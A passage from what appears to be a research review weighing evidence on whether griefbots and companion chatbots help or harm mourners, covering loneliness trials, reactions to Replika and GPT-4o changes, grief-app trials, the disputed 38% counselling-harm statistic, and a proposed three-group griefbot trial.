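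The chatbot's manner made a large difference. In a later experiment with 1,381 people, loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with a caring version of Jessie, by 2.1 points after one with a formal assistant, and not at all after one with a bot that could only help with arithmetic, units and grammar. People also felt much more heard by Jessie (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25). Because Jessie wasn't modelled on anyone they knew, the results fit Fabry and Alfano's idea that emotional support may be enough to make a griefbot helpful, though the experiment included no bot with a familiar personality for comparison.

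De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial. The 314 people who completed it in the chatbot group talked to Jessie, the chatbot, every day, and their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after. A control group of 362 people only answered the loneliness questions once a day. On most days, people who had just talked to Jessie were significantly less lonely than the controls.

But loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, at about the same rate. The controls averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth, so the chatbot users were about as lonely as the controls, or slightly lonelier, before each day's chat. The earlier chats don't seem to have had a lasting effect. If Maureen's griefbot worked the same way, she would feel better every evening but be just as lonely again by the next afternoon.

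### Trials lasting three or four weeks

Longer trials have found little or no benefit. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Participants who wanted to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with people.

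Four weeks after that trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. So a widow who opens her griefbot at eight every evening may have formed a routine, as she might with a crossword.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, report a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers gave 981 people access to ChatGPT and randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject. They found no significant effect of either variation on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether a month with ChatGPT is better or worse than a month without it.

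The largest trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To vary how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship with the user, the researchers used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. Users can often talk a chatbot out of a manner set by written instructions, but they couldn't remove the effect of the steering vector this way.

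The researchers used five versions of the chatbot. The warm ones joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and impersonal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own emotional concerns or government policy, and gave half the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations.

At the start and end of the month, participants completed an eight-item loneliness scale, six questions about their contact with friends and relatives, and short questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The warm and cold versions led to the same emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. On the grief measure that Franzen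 and Lenferink used, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would be less than half a point on a scale from 10 to 50. The difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations, which was also not significant.

People who talked about their emotional concerns ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether the emotional conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once. The emotional group did no worse than these people, while the policy group did slightly better. This suggests that the gap arose mainly because the policy conversations helped slightly, not because talking about personal troubles did harm. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to talk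 once or every weekday.

| Trial | Length and number of people | What varied at random | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 7 days, 676 who finished | Daily chat, or questions only | Less lonely straight after a chat |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days, 183 | Daily chat, or word games | No overall effect on loneliness or relationships |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks, 981 | Text or voice, and type of conversation | No significant effects |
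| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, 2,028 | Warmth, topic and memory | No effect of warmth on emotional or social health |

Only the first two trials had a group without a chatbot. The first found a benefit because participants reported how they felt a minute or two after a friendly conversation.

### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave a cigarette he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues tested whether the same split could develop with a chatbot.

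They measured liking after every conversation by asking people how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting once a week by asking people how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Both measures ran from 0 to 100.

People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. About half of that change came from people tiring of the warm versions and half from people coming to like the cold ones. Sadness at the end of the week rose by about two points a week on average, and slightly faster with warmer versions. People who had talked to a warm version were also more interested in using AI for companionship in future.

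Sadness at parting and fading novelty could also describe a good friendship after its first few weeks. Kirk and colleagues reply that friends come to feel better understood over time, whereas their participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on. That reply is fair, but the evidence that wanting grew has another weakness. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it may reflect a reaction to the approaching end rather than a craving that grew from week to week.

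Sadness rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, and both rose for 45%. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person will show rising sadness with falling liking for every 23 who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm chatbot is also used for emotional conversations and the cold one for politics. They call this pattern a signal of dependency. But it depends only on whether each measure went up or down, so very small changes could count. It also doesn't show that anyone struggled to limit their use of the chatbot or neglected other people for it. The trial offered one short session a day, which left little opportunity for either.

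The researchers also measured behaviour by telling participants at the end of the month that the servers would be shut down and that they could either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, yet 44% did it. The odds were twice as high as among people who had used the chatbot only once. Some of this is probably politeness, as people also say "please" and "thank you" to machines. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions. A curt reply could similarly hurt a widow saying goodbye to a simulation of her husband.

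These results suggest two problems for griefbot research. People in the Colorado sessions judged griefbots after a single meeting, when a warm chatbot may be most appealing. And a mourner's answer to Kirk and colleagues' question about sadness would be ambiguous. If Maureen said she was sad that her conversations with the simulated Colin were over for the week, she might be missing the bot or her husband. A griefbot study would have to ask about each separately.

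Warmth could also affect people differently in griefbots than in companions. In the trial, people were most attached to moderately warm versions and less attached to the warmest, perhaps because they were put off when a machine claimed to have had a life. Maureen expects the simulation of Colin to talk about his life, and might be put off if it didn't.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a kind of attachment that neither measure would detect. Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts that Replika users wrote on Reddit between 2017 and 2021. Some users felt that their companion had its own needs and emotions, which they had to look after. A mourner might feel this more strongly, especially one who had nursed the dead person through a long illness. She could keep opening the app out of duty, without enjoying it or missing it when it was closed.

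### People who use chatbots the most

In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues assigned chatbot versions at random but let participants choose how much to use them. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This finding is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that heavier use caused the worse outcomes, though the trial is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely.

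If Maureen were in the trial and quarrelled with her daughter in the second week, she might talk to the chatbot for two hours a night instead of ten minutes, and be lonelier at the end of the month. The trial's data would look the same whether the quarrel caused both the long chats and the loneliness, or the chatbot did some of the harm because the long chats kept her from ringing her daughter to make up.

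*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. But people may also turn to chatbots because their friends are drifting away.

Alongside the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* analysed more than 4 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. With samples this large, researchers can measure a correlation very precisely and still not know what causes it.

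The trials and the correlations are consistent with each other. Chatbots may have very little effect on most people, and people who are already struggling may use them most. Or heavy use may cause harm that these trials couldn't detect. Someone who attended every session in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked to the chatbot for about three and a half hours at most, while Maureen talks to her griefbot for more than 13 hours in four weeks. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning how much people use a chatbot, as well as which one.

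### Replika's update in February 2023

Companies sometimes change or close a chatbot without warning. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment, because the timing doesn't depend on how any particular user is feeling.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". About seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

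De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, using software to classify the mood of each post. After the February update, negative posts rose from 23 to 141 per day and positive posts from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It fell slightly in the two comparison periods, which were the same weeks of 2022 and the weeks around another Replika update in June 2023.

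Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%). *Alignment Is Not Enough* presents this fivefold increase in share as causal evidence that changes to an app can damage mental health, but De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit study can't establish causation.

The comparisons leave little doubt that the update upset people, but it is much less clear how many became ill, or for how long. The researchers had no measure of anyone's mental health before the update, so some of the 63 posts may have come from people who had been struggling for years and now had a reason to write about it. Many users were also angry as customers, and posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Users who weren't bothered by the update had little reason to post.

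Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad. They found that 65 clearly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the feeling that the writer's Replika was gone. So some users did describe a loss, but the software's counts overstate how many.

De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their companion had ceased to exist. They rated how much they would mourn it at 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Even these users, recruited through Replika's official channels and so probably more devoted than most, expected to mourn a pet more. The survey didn't ask about the death of a person.

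In a further experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined their companion turning cold expected much more mourning (51) than those who imagined it staying the same (8). The figure was 39 if the companion turned cold but they could go back to the old version. In another experiment, on improvements, expected mourning was 14 with no change, 21 if the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 if it could also love hundreds of other users at once.

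These are guesses about imaginary events, and people may recover from a real update faster than they expect. But the results suggest a risk that griefbot companies could easily overlook. A newer model might make fewer mistakes and still sound less like Colin. Maureen would then lose the version she was used to because of a change the company considered an improvement. An option to keep the old version might help.

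### Soulmate and GPT-4o

Replika's users still had a companion after the update, but users of Soulmate, another companion app, lost theirs completely when the service shut down in 2023. Jaime Banks studied this kind of loss in "Deletion, departure, death" (2024). Kirk and colleagues cite her study, along with press reports about Replika and Soulmate, as circumstantial evidence that losing a companion distresses some users. The Soulmate shutdown is the closest parallel to a griefbot company going out of business, but users' reports after losing a companion can't show how they would have felt if the app had stayed open.

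A much larger group lost a chatbot that wasn't designed as a companion. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users called the new model "cold" and "soulless", and OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that developers would also lose access to GPT-4o from February.

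*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined social media posts from the first 48 hours after the switch. Of the Japanese posts, 78.4% expressed attachment to the model, compared with 38.2% of the English ones. The paper concludes that some communities respond to such a change as a loss much more quickly than others. However, Japanese and English speakers may also talk about chatbots differently, and the study did not compare levels of distress.

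Some users wrote about GPT-4o as if it had died. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one who was "in full grief mode" and another who had named the chatbot Hugh and wished for "a chance to say goodbye". These people clearly felt a loss, but we can't tell from the posts what share of users grieved, because people who didn't care about the switch are unlikely to have written about it. Two days is also too short to distinguish grief from brief distress.

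*Empathy Is Not What Changed* notes that no earlier study had measured whether users' claims about the models were true. It compared several generations of GPT models and concluded that their empathy had not changed. If that is right, a chatbot can be just as empathetic as before and still feel like a stranger, because users were attached to a particular manner. That would be a serious problem for a griefbot, which exists to reproduce one person's manner.

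This kind of loss could also affect people who have never paid for a griefbot. Most of the people Li and Lan interviewed had built theirs on a general-purpose chatbot. A company that replaces the model behind such a chatbot may suddenly change how a simulated grandmother talks, without knowing that the simulation exists.

### When the person has already died

Someone who loses a Replika companion loses the only version of that character. Maureen has already lost Colin, and if the company behind her griefbot closed, she would lose an imitation of him. That could plausibly hurt either more or less than losing an invented companion.

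Losing the bot might hurt more because it would repeat the first loss. Colin died suddenly of a heart attack, and if the bot closed suddenly, Maureen would again have no chance to say goodbye. If the bot had slowed the learning that O'Connor describes, she might also have to do some of that learning after the closure. Jessica Pereira's sister raised a similar worry about Joshua Barbeau.

Losing the bot might hurt less because Maureen would still have everything it was made from. She would have eight years of text messages, her photographs and memories of her marriage, whereas a Replika user may have nothing except the chats. She has also known all along that the real Colin was dead. If she had come to need the bot less, as Barbeau did, she might hardly miss it.

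A chatbot that does nothing for the average person's loneliness might help a new widow, who is much lonelier. It might also do her more harm, because she already longs for her husband and the bot talks like him. None of the studies of Replika or GPT-4o can show which is more likely, because the researchers didn't know whether users were bereaved. The randomised trials have a similar limitation. Kirk and colleagues studied a representative sample of 2,028 British adults, some of whom must have been recently bereaved, but don't report results for them separately.

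Questionnaires on dependence would also need changes before researchers used them with mourners. Thinking about a companion chatbot all day may be a sign of dependence on it, but a widow may think about her husband all day because she is grieving, whether or not she uses an app.

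## Trials of grief apps and the dispute over whether grief counselling harms

Trials of companion chatbots seldom record whether participants are bereaved. Trials of grief apps and online grief therapy recruit only bereaved people and measure their grief, often with a version of the questionnaire Maureen filled in. None of these programmes imitates a dead person, but like simulations of the dead, they are software that mourners use mostly at home. The trials show how easily researchers can miss the people such software harms.

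### An app for bereaved parents

The My Grief app explains grief, lets people track their grief, offers exercises such as writing about memories of the loss, and lists places to get help. In *My grief app for prolonged grief in bereaved parents*, Sveen, Eisma and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 126 parents to the app and 122 to a waiting list. After three months, prolonged grief and post-traumatic stress had eased more in the app group, but the effects were small. Depression had not eased significantly more.

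Fifteen of the 126 people who got the app (12%) reported negative experiences, such as painful memories that the app brought back. But only 67 of the 126 filled in the grief questionnaire at three months, and 15 out of 67 is 22%. A painful memory isn't necessarily harmful, since grief therapy brings up such memories on purpose.

*A 1‐year follow‐up of the My Grief app for prolonged grief* (Eisma, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that grief in the app group had fallen by an average of 0.49 standard deviations at three months, 0.54 at six and 0.57 at twelve. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

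These figures compare parents with their own earlier scores. The parents on the waiting list got the app after three months and answered no more surveys, so nobody knows how much grief would have eased without it. The children had died almost five years earlier on average, so the passage of time is a weaker explanation for the improvement than it would be for new widows. But people may sign up for a study when they feel unusually bad, and they would then tend to feel better later even without the app.

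Only 56 of the 126 parents answered at twelve months. The other 70 had started with much the same symptoms, but that doesn't show how they felt by the end of the year.

Most parents also stopped using the app. Almost everyone who answered had used it in the first three months, but only 30% used it in the next three and 26% in the last six. Parents who used it more didn't improve significantly more. Eisma and colleagues suggest that having the app may have been enough to make people feel supported, or that people stopped once they felt better. Falling use of a griefbot could likewise mean that its users feel better.

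### When the comparison group also gets help

Outperforming a waiting list is easy, because the people on it know they are getting nothing yet. In *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement*, Welzel, Pabst and colleagues (2025) used a harder test, randomly assigning 177 people aged 60 or over in Germany to an eight-part online programme or an information brochure about grief. Four months later, grief scores had fallen by about two points in both groups, on a scale from 11 to 55. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.56 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.30 to 3.44.

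Of the 68 people in the programme group who rated it, 93% were satisfied or very satisfied. So users can be satisfied with a grief programme that works no better than a brochure, which is another reason to distrust satisfaction figures like Empathy's 97% as evidence of benefit.

The trial recorded one adverse event, in which a participant rushed through all the modules against the researchers' advice and became more distressed. The distress eased after a psychotherapist phoned several times. By contrast, no researcher was monitoring Joshua Barbeau's first chat with the simulated Jessica, which lasted more than ten hours.

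The Swedish trial *Effects and User-Reported Experiences of a Self-Management Mobile Health App* (2026) tested an app called Alba with 126 people aged 12 to 19 who had lost a parent or sibling. Half got the app, and half got a website with some of the app's explanations but none of its exercises. The groups did not differ significantly in prolonged grief at two months, which was the main test, or at six months. At twelve months, the app group had improved more, with an effect size of 0.64.

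A late benefit is possible. Some teenagers said the app made them sad by bringing up their loss, and facing grief could hurt at first and help later. But users had spent only about an hour in the app during the first two months, and 49 of the 126 missed at least one assessment, so the twelve-month result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Still, it suggests that an eight-week griefbot study could miss both benefits and harms.

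### Trials still under way

Spring PGD is an online therapy for prolonged grief disorder (PGD) from Cardiff University. People work through eight steps with about three hours of help from a therapist. The therapy draws partly on the idea of continuing bonds and includes exercises on staying connected with the dead person. *Spring PGD versus waiting list control* (Lewis, Smalley and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 42 adults with PGD. Half start the therapy at once and the others wait 11 weeks. The main measure is the PG-13-R.

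This trial tests whether a larger trial is practical and is too small to show whether the therapy works. The researchers set limits in advance that would make them stop and rethink, including adverse effects in more than 10% of participants and a dropout rate above 40%. According to ISRCTN's *Feasibility randomised controlled trial of Spring PGD* (2025), all 42 participants had enrolled by December 2025 and the study was due to end in September 2026. The entry lists no results.

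The University of Oxford is testing internet-based cognitive therapy for prolonged grief (iCT-PG), which has 12 online sessions and a weekly call from a therapist. In a pilot study with no control group, seven of eight patients improved by more than measurement error and nobody got worse by that much. But with only eight patients, the true rate of deterioration could be as high as 31%. ISRCTN's *Therapist-assisted internet-based cognitive therapy for prolonged grief (iCT-PG)* (2025) describes the randomised trial, which has a 14-week waiting list and runs until June 2028. Its main measure is the International Prolonged Grief Disorder Scale, a different questionnaire from the pilot's. Interviewers who don't know which group a patient is in will also rate symptoms, which guards against patients reporting milder symptoms because they liked the therapy.

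A trial at Peking University comes closest of these to a griefbot study because it uses a large language model. Tundra Space's *AI-GF-GNW on Prolonged Grief Reactions*, an entry in a directory of clinical trials, describes the plan for 126 bereaved Chinese people aged 10 to 19 whose symptoms fall short of PGD. They write about their loss three times over six days, for at least 20 minutes each time. One group follows instructions and gets a reply from the model after each piece. A second follows the same instructions but sees only a message confirming that the writing was submitted. The third writes freely about the loss. The trial was due to start in May 2026 and finish a year later, and it has no results yet.

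If the first group does better than the second, the model's replies are the likely reason, because everything else is the same. Shear's trials couldn't isolate the effect of the imagined conversation in this way. But the participants can't answer the model, and it doesn't speak as the person who died. A good result would support AI feedback on writing, but it wouldn't show whether an evening with the simulated Colin helps.

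### What the reviews found

Ahluwalia, Bandini and Maglione (2026), in *Care of Bereaved Persons*, reviewed 169 randomised trials for a US government agency. They found moderately strong evidence that individual psychotherapy improves grief, grief disorder and depression. They found weak evidence that expert-led support groups or more contact with health professionals reduce depression. For everything else, including self-help, peer support, drugs, and writing, music and art therapy, the results conflicted, showed no benefit or were too limited to judge. Many of the trials had serious weaknesses, and only 15 included children.

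A griefbot that someone uses alone would count as self-help, so the good results for psychotherapy don't apply to it. One psychiatrist who rated the review objected that it lumps normal and pathological grief together. That matters because an average over all mourners can hide a treatment's benefit to the few who need it.

*Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (Soh, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 articles on six kinds of technology: online support groups, generative chatbots, online memorials, online therapy, virtual reality, and digital reproductions of a dead person's image or voice. The benefits it lists include milder grief and depression. The risks include relying too much on digital contact, misrepresenting the dead person and trivialising sacred customs.

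Griefbots could fall under the chatbots or the reproductions, but the abstract doesn't count them separately and lists the benefits of all six technologies together. Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of griefbots, so the evidence that grief eased probably comes mostly from online therapy. A company could quote the review accurately and still mislead customers about griefbots.

### The claim that counselling harmed 38% of clients

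For several years, many psychologists believed that grief counselling made more than a third of clients worse. The claim came from a 2000 article by Robert Neimeyer, who later warned about anxious griefbot users. He called grief counselling "typically ineffective, and perhaps even deleterious" for people grieving normally. The article gave the share of all clients made worse as 38%, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study* (2007), a press release, gives it as close to 50% for normal grievers. Relias Media's *Timeline* traces the claim from Neimeyer's article to a 2003 national report on bereavement research and a Newsweek article in June 2007.

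Larson and Hoyt (2007), in *What has become of grief counseling?*, traced the figure to Barry Fortner's unpublished 1999 dissertation, which used data from ten studies. Later writers had mostly cited Neimeyer's summary, so they had probably never seen the calculation. Larson and Hoyt arranged for two statistical experts to review the calculation, and both concluded that it was fatally flawed.

Fortner used a statistic called treatment-induced deterioration effects (TIDE) to try to infer harm from how widely scores varied, instead of counting people whose grief got worse. If counselling helps some people and harms others, treated people's scores should vary more than untreated people's, even if the two averages are about the same.

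An invented example shows how such a calculation can produce 38%. Untreated mourners average 30 on a grief scale, with a standard deviation of 7. Treated mourners average 29.7, with a standard deviation of 8. Line up each group from the mildest grief to the most severe, and compare the people at the same place in each line. They have equal scores where

29.7 + 8z = 30 + 7z

which gives z = 0.3, or 0.3 standard deviations above each group's average. Beyond that point, the treated person always has the higher score. If scores follow the usual bell curve, 38% of people are beyond it, so the calculation implies that counselling harmed 38% of clients, although the treated group did slightly better on average.

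The main flaw is that TIDE does not account for chance differences in the spread of scores. With 40 people in each group, standard deviations of around 7 or 8 would differ by a point or more about two times in five, even if counselling had no effect on anyone. If both had been 7.5, TIDE would have given a result of nobody harmed. If scores had varied more in the untreated group than in the counselled group, the result would again have been 38%, but the people counted as harmed would have been those with the mildest grief.

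When the two averages are nearly equal, any difference in spread moves the result towards 50%. Counselling changes the average for normal grievers very little, which may be why their figure was so high.

The words "got worse" were also misleading. *Is Bereavement Counseling the Victim of a Statistic* (2012) explains that the claim was that 38% of clients would have done better with no treatment. That could include people whose grief eased a lot with counselling but would have eased even more without it.

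Fortner later told Larson that the formula printed in the dissertation also had a typing error, which reversed the sign of z. In the example, this would turn 38% into 62%. Correcting the sign doesn't solve the problem of chance.

### What remained of the case against counselling

Weak evidence that grief counselling harms people doesn't show that it is harmless or that it helps. In *Let's Be Realistic*, Bonanno and Lilienfeld (2008) accepted that nobody had reviewed the TIDE statistic before the claim spread, but accused Larson and Hoyt of unwarranted optimism. Three analyses that pooled trials of grief counselling had found average effects of 0.43, 0.11 and 0.14. Larson and Hoyt relied on the 0.43 figure, from an analysis Hoyt had co-written, but even that was small compared with about 0.80 for psychotherapy in general. Two studies that included social activities had an average effect of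 −0.35, meaning participants did worse than the comparison groups.

Larson and Hoyt reasonably attributed the low averages to how studies recruited participants. Many recruited people through advertisements, often two years or more after the death, whereas ordinary clients come because they want help. In studies of people who had sought counselling themselves, the effects were about as large as those of other psychotherapy.

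Both sides thought treatment worked for people with severe grief. Bonanno and Lilienfeld objected mainly to offering it to everyone. Eisma and colleagues later described it as well established that treatment helps bereaved people with raised symptoms, while programmes for all bereaved adults are not effective. A griefbot might similarly do nothing for most mourners and still help or harm the minority with severe grief, so an average effect near zero wouldn't show whether it is safe.

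### Counting people who get worse

Researchers can now look for harm in a better way, by measuring each person before and after treatment and counting those who got worse by more than measurement error. They usually use the reliable change index for this, as Franzen and Lenferink did.

In the My Grief trial, the parents' starting scores had a standard deviation of 8.86 and the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.88, so the typical error in one score was 8.86 × √(1 − 0.88), or 3.07 points. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in a change was 3.07 × √2, or 4.34 points. If nobody's grief changed, 95% of the measured changes would be within 8.5 points of zero (1.96 × 4.34).

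Scores are whole numbers, so only a change of at least nine points in a parent's score counts. A parent whose score rises from 33 to 41 is classed as unchanged, and one whose score rises to 42 is classed as deteriorated.

Researchers have to fix this threshold before they see the results, because it depends on which kind of reliability they use. The reliability of 0.88 measures how well the answers to different items agree. For the same questionnaire, Welzel and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.80, which measures how similar people's scores are when they fill it in twice. Using 0.80 raises the threshold from nine points to eleven. A griefbot company that could choose afterwards could use the higher threshold to leave some harmed customers out of its count.

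The index also stops at 55, so a parent who starts at 50 can't score nine points worse, however bad things become. People with the most severe grief should be the main concern in a griefbot study, which would need another measure for them, such as whether they can still work.

Even a well-chosen threshold for deterioration isn't enough without a comparison group. If 100 people's grief doesn't change, two or three will still seem to have deteriorated because of measurement error. Others will get worse for reasons unrelated to the treatment, such as a second death in the family. In Welzel and colleagues' trial, grief scores rose in 25% of the people with the online programme and 30% of those with the brochure. The average increases were 4.0 and 3.4 points, so many of these increases were probably noise.

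*Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of Web-Based and Mobile Interventions*, a trial in working adults, cites estimates that 5 to 10% of people deteriorate after ordinary psychotherapy. It found broadly similar rates in people who used its online programmes and people who didn't. If 7% of griefbot users deteriorated, the griefbot could have harmed nobody or most of that 7%, depending on the rate among similar mourners who didn't use one.

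### People who disappear from the results

People who feel worse may stop answering questionnaires, and then their decline won't show up in any index. The table shows how many people were missing from each group in three grief trials. The third, *A pilot feasibility randomised controlled trial of an online cancer bereavement group* (King, Smith and colleagues, 2026), compared therapist-led video groups with a waiting list.

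| Trial | Missing from the treatment group | Missing from the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Welzel and colleagues | 6 of 87 (7%) | 1 of 90 (1%) |
| Alba app (missed any assessment) | 23 of 61 (38%) | 26 of 65 (40%) |
| King and colleagues | 32 of 63 (51%) | 13 of 61 (21%) |

King and colleagues found that grief eased much more in the treatment group than on the waiting list, but only 31 of the 63 people assigned to treatment answered the final questionnaire. Suppose 13 of those 31 had improved reliably and nobody else in the group had. The researchers could truthfully report a rate of 42% among those who answered, but the rate among all 63 would be 21%.

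Dropout can be misleading even when it is equal between groups. The two groups in the Alba trial lost similar numbers, but those who left the app group had started with more post-traumatic stress and depression than those who left the website group. Unguided programmes can also lose many people. Lewis and colleagues describe one online grief trial in which only 39.5% finished the programme, and another in which 40.6% dropped out, most often because they had no therapist to help them.

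How researchers count participants with missing data can change whether a treatment appears harmful. The review *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes a trial in which 3% of the treated people who finished had deteriorated, compared with 8% of the control group. When the researchers counted everyone missing from the treatment group as worse, its rate rose to 12.1%. By contrast, in *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic*, six of the 26 people in the treatment group never completed the final questionnaire, and the researchers counted all six as unchanged.

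Both assumptions are guesses. Rebecca Nolan stopped using her bot because it upset her, while a widower might stop because he has started going out again. Researchers running a griefbot trial should phone people who leave and ask why. If they can't reach everyone, they should report deterioration in each group twice, first assuming that the people they couldn't reach were unchanged, then assuming that all of them had got worse. If the griefbot looks safe only when the missing people are assumed to be unchanged, the trial hasn't shown that it is safe.

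## Studies that could show whether griefbots help or harm

Each kind of evidence described so far can establish something different.

| Evidence | Who took part | Compared with | How long | Outcome | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Four griefbot users | Nobody | One session to about six months | The user's own description | That a reaction can happen |
| Surveys of continuing bonds | Mourners in general | Mourners with weaker bonds | One survey to five years | Grief symptoms | Whether strong bonds and severe grief go together |
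| Trials of Shear's therapy | Patients with severe, lasting grief | Another therapy, or a placebo pill with supportive visits | Four to five months | Improvement as rated by a clinician | That the whole treatment works |
| Interviews | 36 users of griefbots or companion chatbots | Nobody | A week or two to five years of use | What users say | Which benefits and harms to measure |
| False-memory experiments | Adults without griefbots | No chatbot, or a written text | Up to a week | False details remembered | That a chatbot can create false memories |
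| Colorado sessions | 16 mourners | A second version of the bot | One hour | Preference | Which version people like at first |
| Companion chatbot trials | Adults in general | No chatbot, word games or a colder chatbot | One to four weeks | Loneliness, social contact, attachment to the chatbot | Short-term effects on people who are mostly not grieving |
| Trials of grief apps | Mourners | A waiting list, brochure or website | Two to twelve months | Grief score | Effects of software that imitates nobody |

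No one appears to have followed griefbot users for months alongside similar mourners who had no griefbot.

### A trial with three groups

A better study would recruit adults who want a griefbot but haven't yet used one. Many of them would try one anyway, so the trial would add little risk. The results would apply to people who buy these services, but not to bereaved people who find the idea repellent.

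The researchers would assign each person at random to one of three groups:

- a griefbot built from the dead person's messages
- a supportive chatbot with the same underlying model and the same app, which talks about the loss but has an invented name and imitates nobody
- delayed access, meaning no chatbot from the researchers for a year, then a griefbot for anyone who still wants one

If chance put more recently bereaved people in one group, that group's grief would probably ease faster whatever they used. To prevent this imbalance, the researchers would first sort participants by time since the death (under six months, six to twelve months, or longer) and by attachment anxiety (low or high). They would then randomise participants separately within each of the six combinations.

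Grief researchers already design trials this way. In *Responding to grief-related needs in older adults*, Neto and three colleagues (2026) describe one called GriefDiff. They plan to sort 324 Portuguese adults aged 60 or over, bereaved a month to a year earlier, by risk of prolonged grief and need for mutual support. They will then assign them to an information session with text-message reminders, a self-help web app, or weekly groups led by a psychologist. The main outcome is the PG-13-R score, and they also use a nine-item attachment questionnaire that a griefbot trial could borrow.

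### What each comparison would show

Comparing the griefbot group with the delayed-access group would show whether offering mourners a griefbot leaves them better or worse off than making them wait. Maureen would want to know this before paying for a subscription. But if the griefbot group did better, the benefit might come from the company of a friendly chatbot rather than from its resemblance to the person who died.

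Comparing the griefbot with the supportive chatbot would isolate the effect of imitating the dead person, which would test Krueger and Osler's idea that the person's manner matters. Comparing the supportive chatbot with delayed access would show whether that chatbot helps mourners at all.

Suppose average grief scores fall by six points with the griefbot, six with the supportive chatbot and four with delayed access. That would mean chatting helped but imitating the dead person added nothing. If the falls were instead four, six and four, the griefbot would look harmless compared with delayed access, but its users would have done better with a chatbot that didn't imitate anyone they knew. A trial with only two of these groups could not make both comparisons.

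With three comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 12%. Neto and colleagues deal with this by testing their most important comparison first and the next one only if the first is statistically significant. That works for average benefit, but some people can get worse even when the average improves, so the researchers should report deterioration in every group whatever the first test finds.

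The researchers can't hide from Maureen whether her chatbot imitates Colin. If she hoped for Colin and got a stranger called Alex, disappointment could keep her grief score high and make the griefbot look better than it is. The researchers could ask everyone at the start how much they expect each option to help. Interviewers who don't know which group each person is in could diagnose prolonged grief disorder (PGD). Neither step would remove the problem entirely.

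People in the delayed-access group could make their own griefbot with an ordinary chatbot, as most of Li and Lan's participants did. If 20% of them do, and 20% of the griefbot group never open theirs, use differs between the groups by 60 percentage points instead of 100, and an effect of 0.5 standard deviations on users would appear as a difference of 0.3 between the groups. The researchers should still compare people by the group they were assigned to, and report how many in each group used the study's griefbot, one they made themselves, or none. Leaving out everyone who departed from the plan could make the groups less alike, because people who secretly build a griefbot may be those who miss the dead person most.

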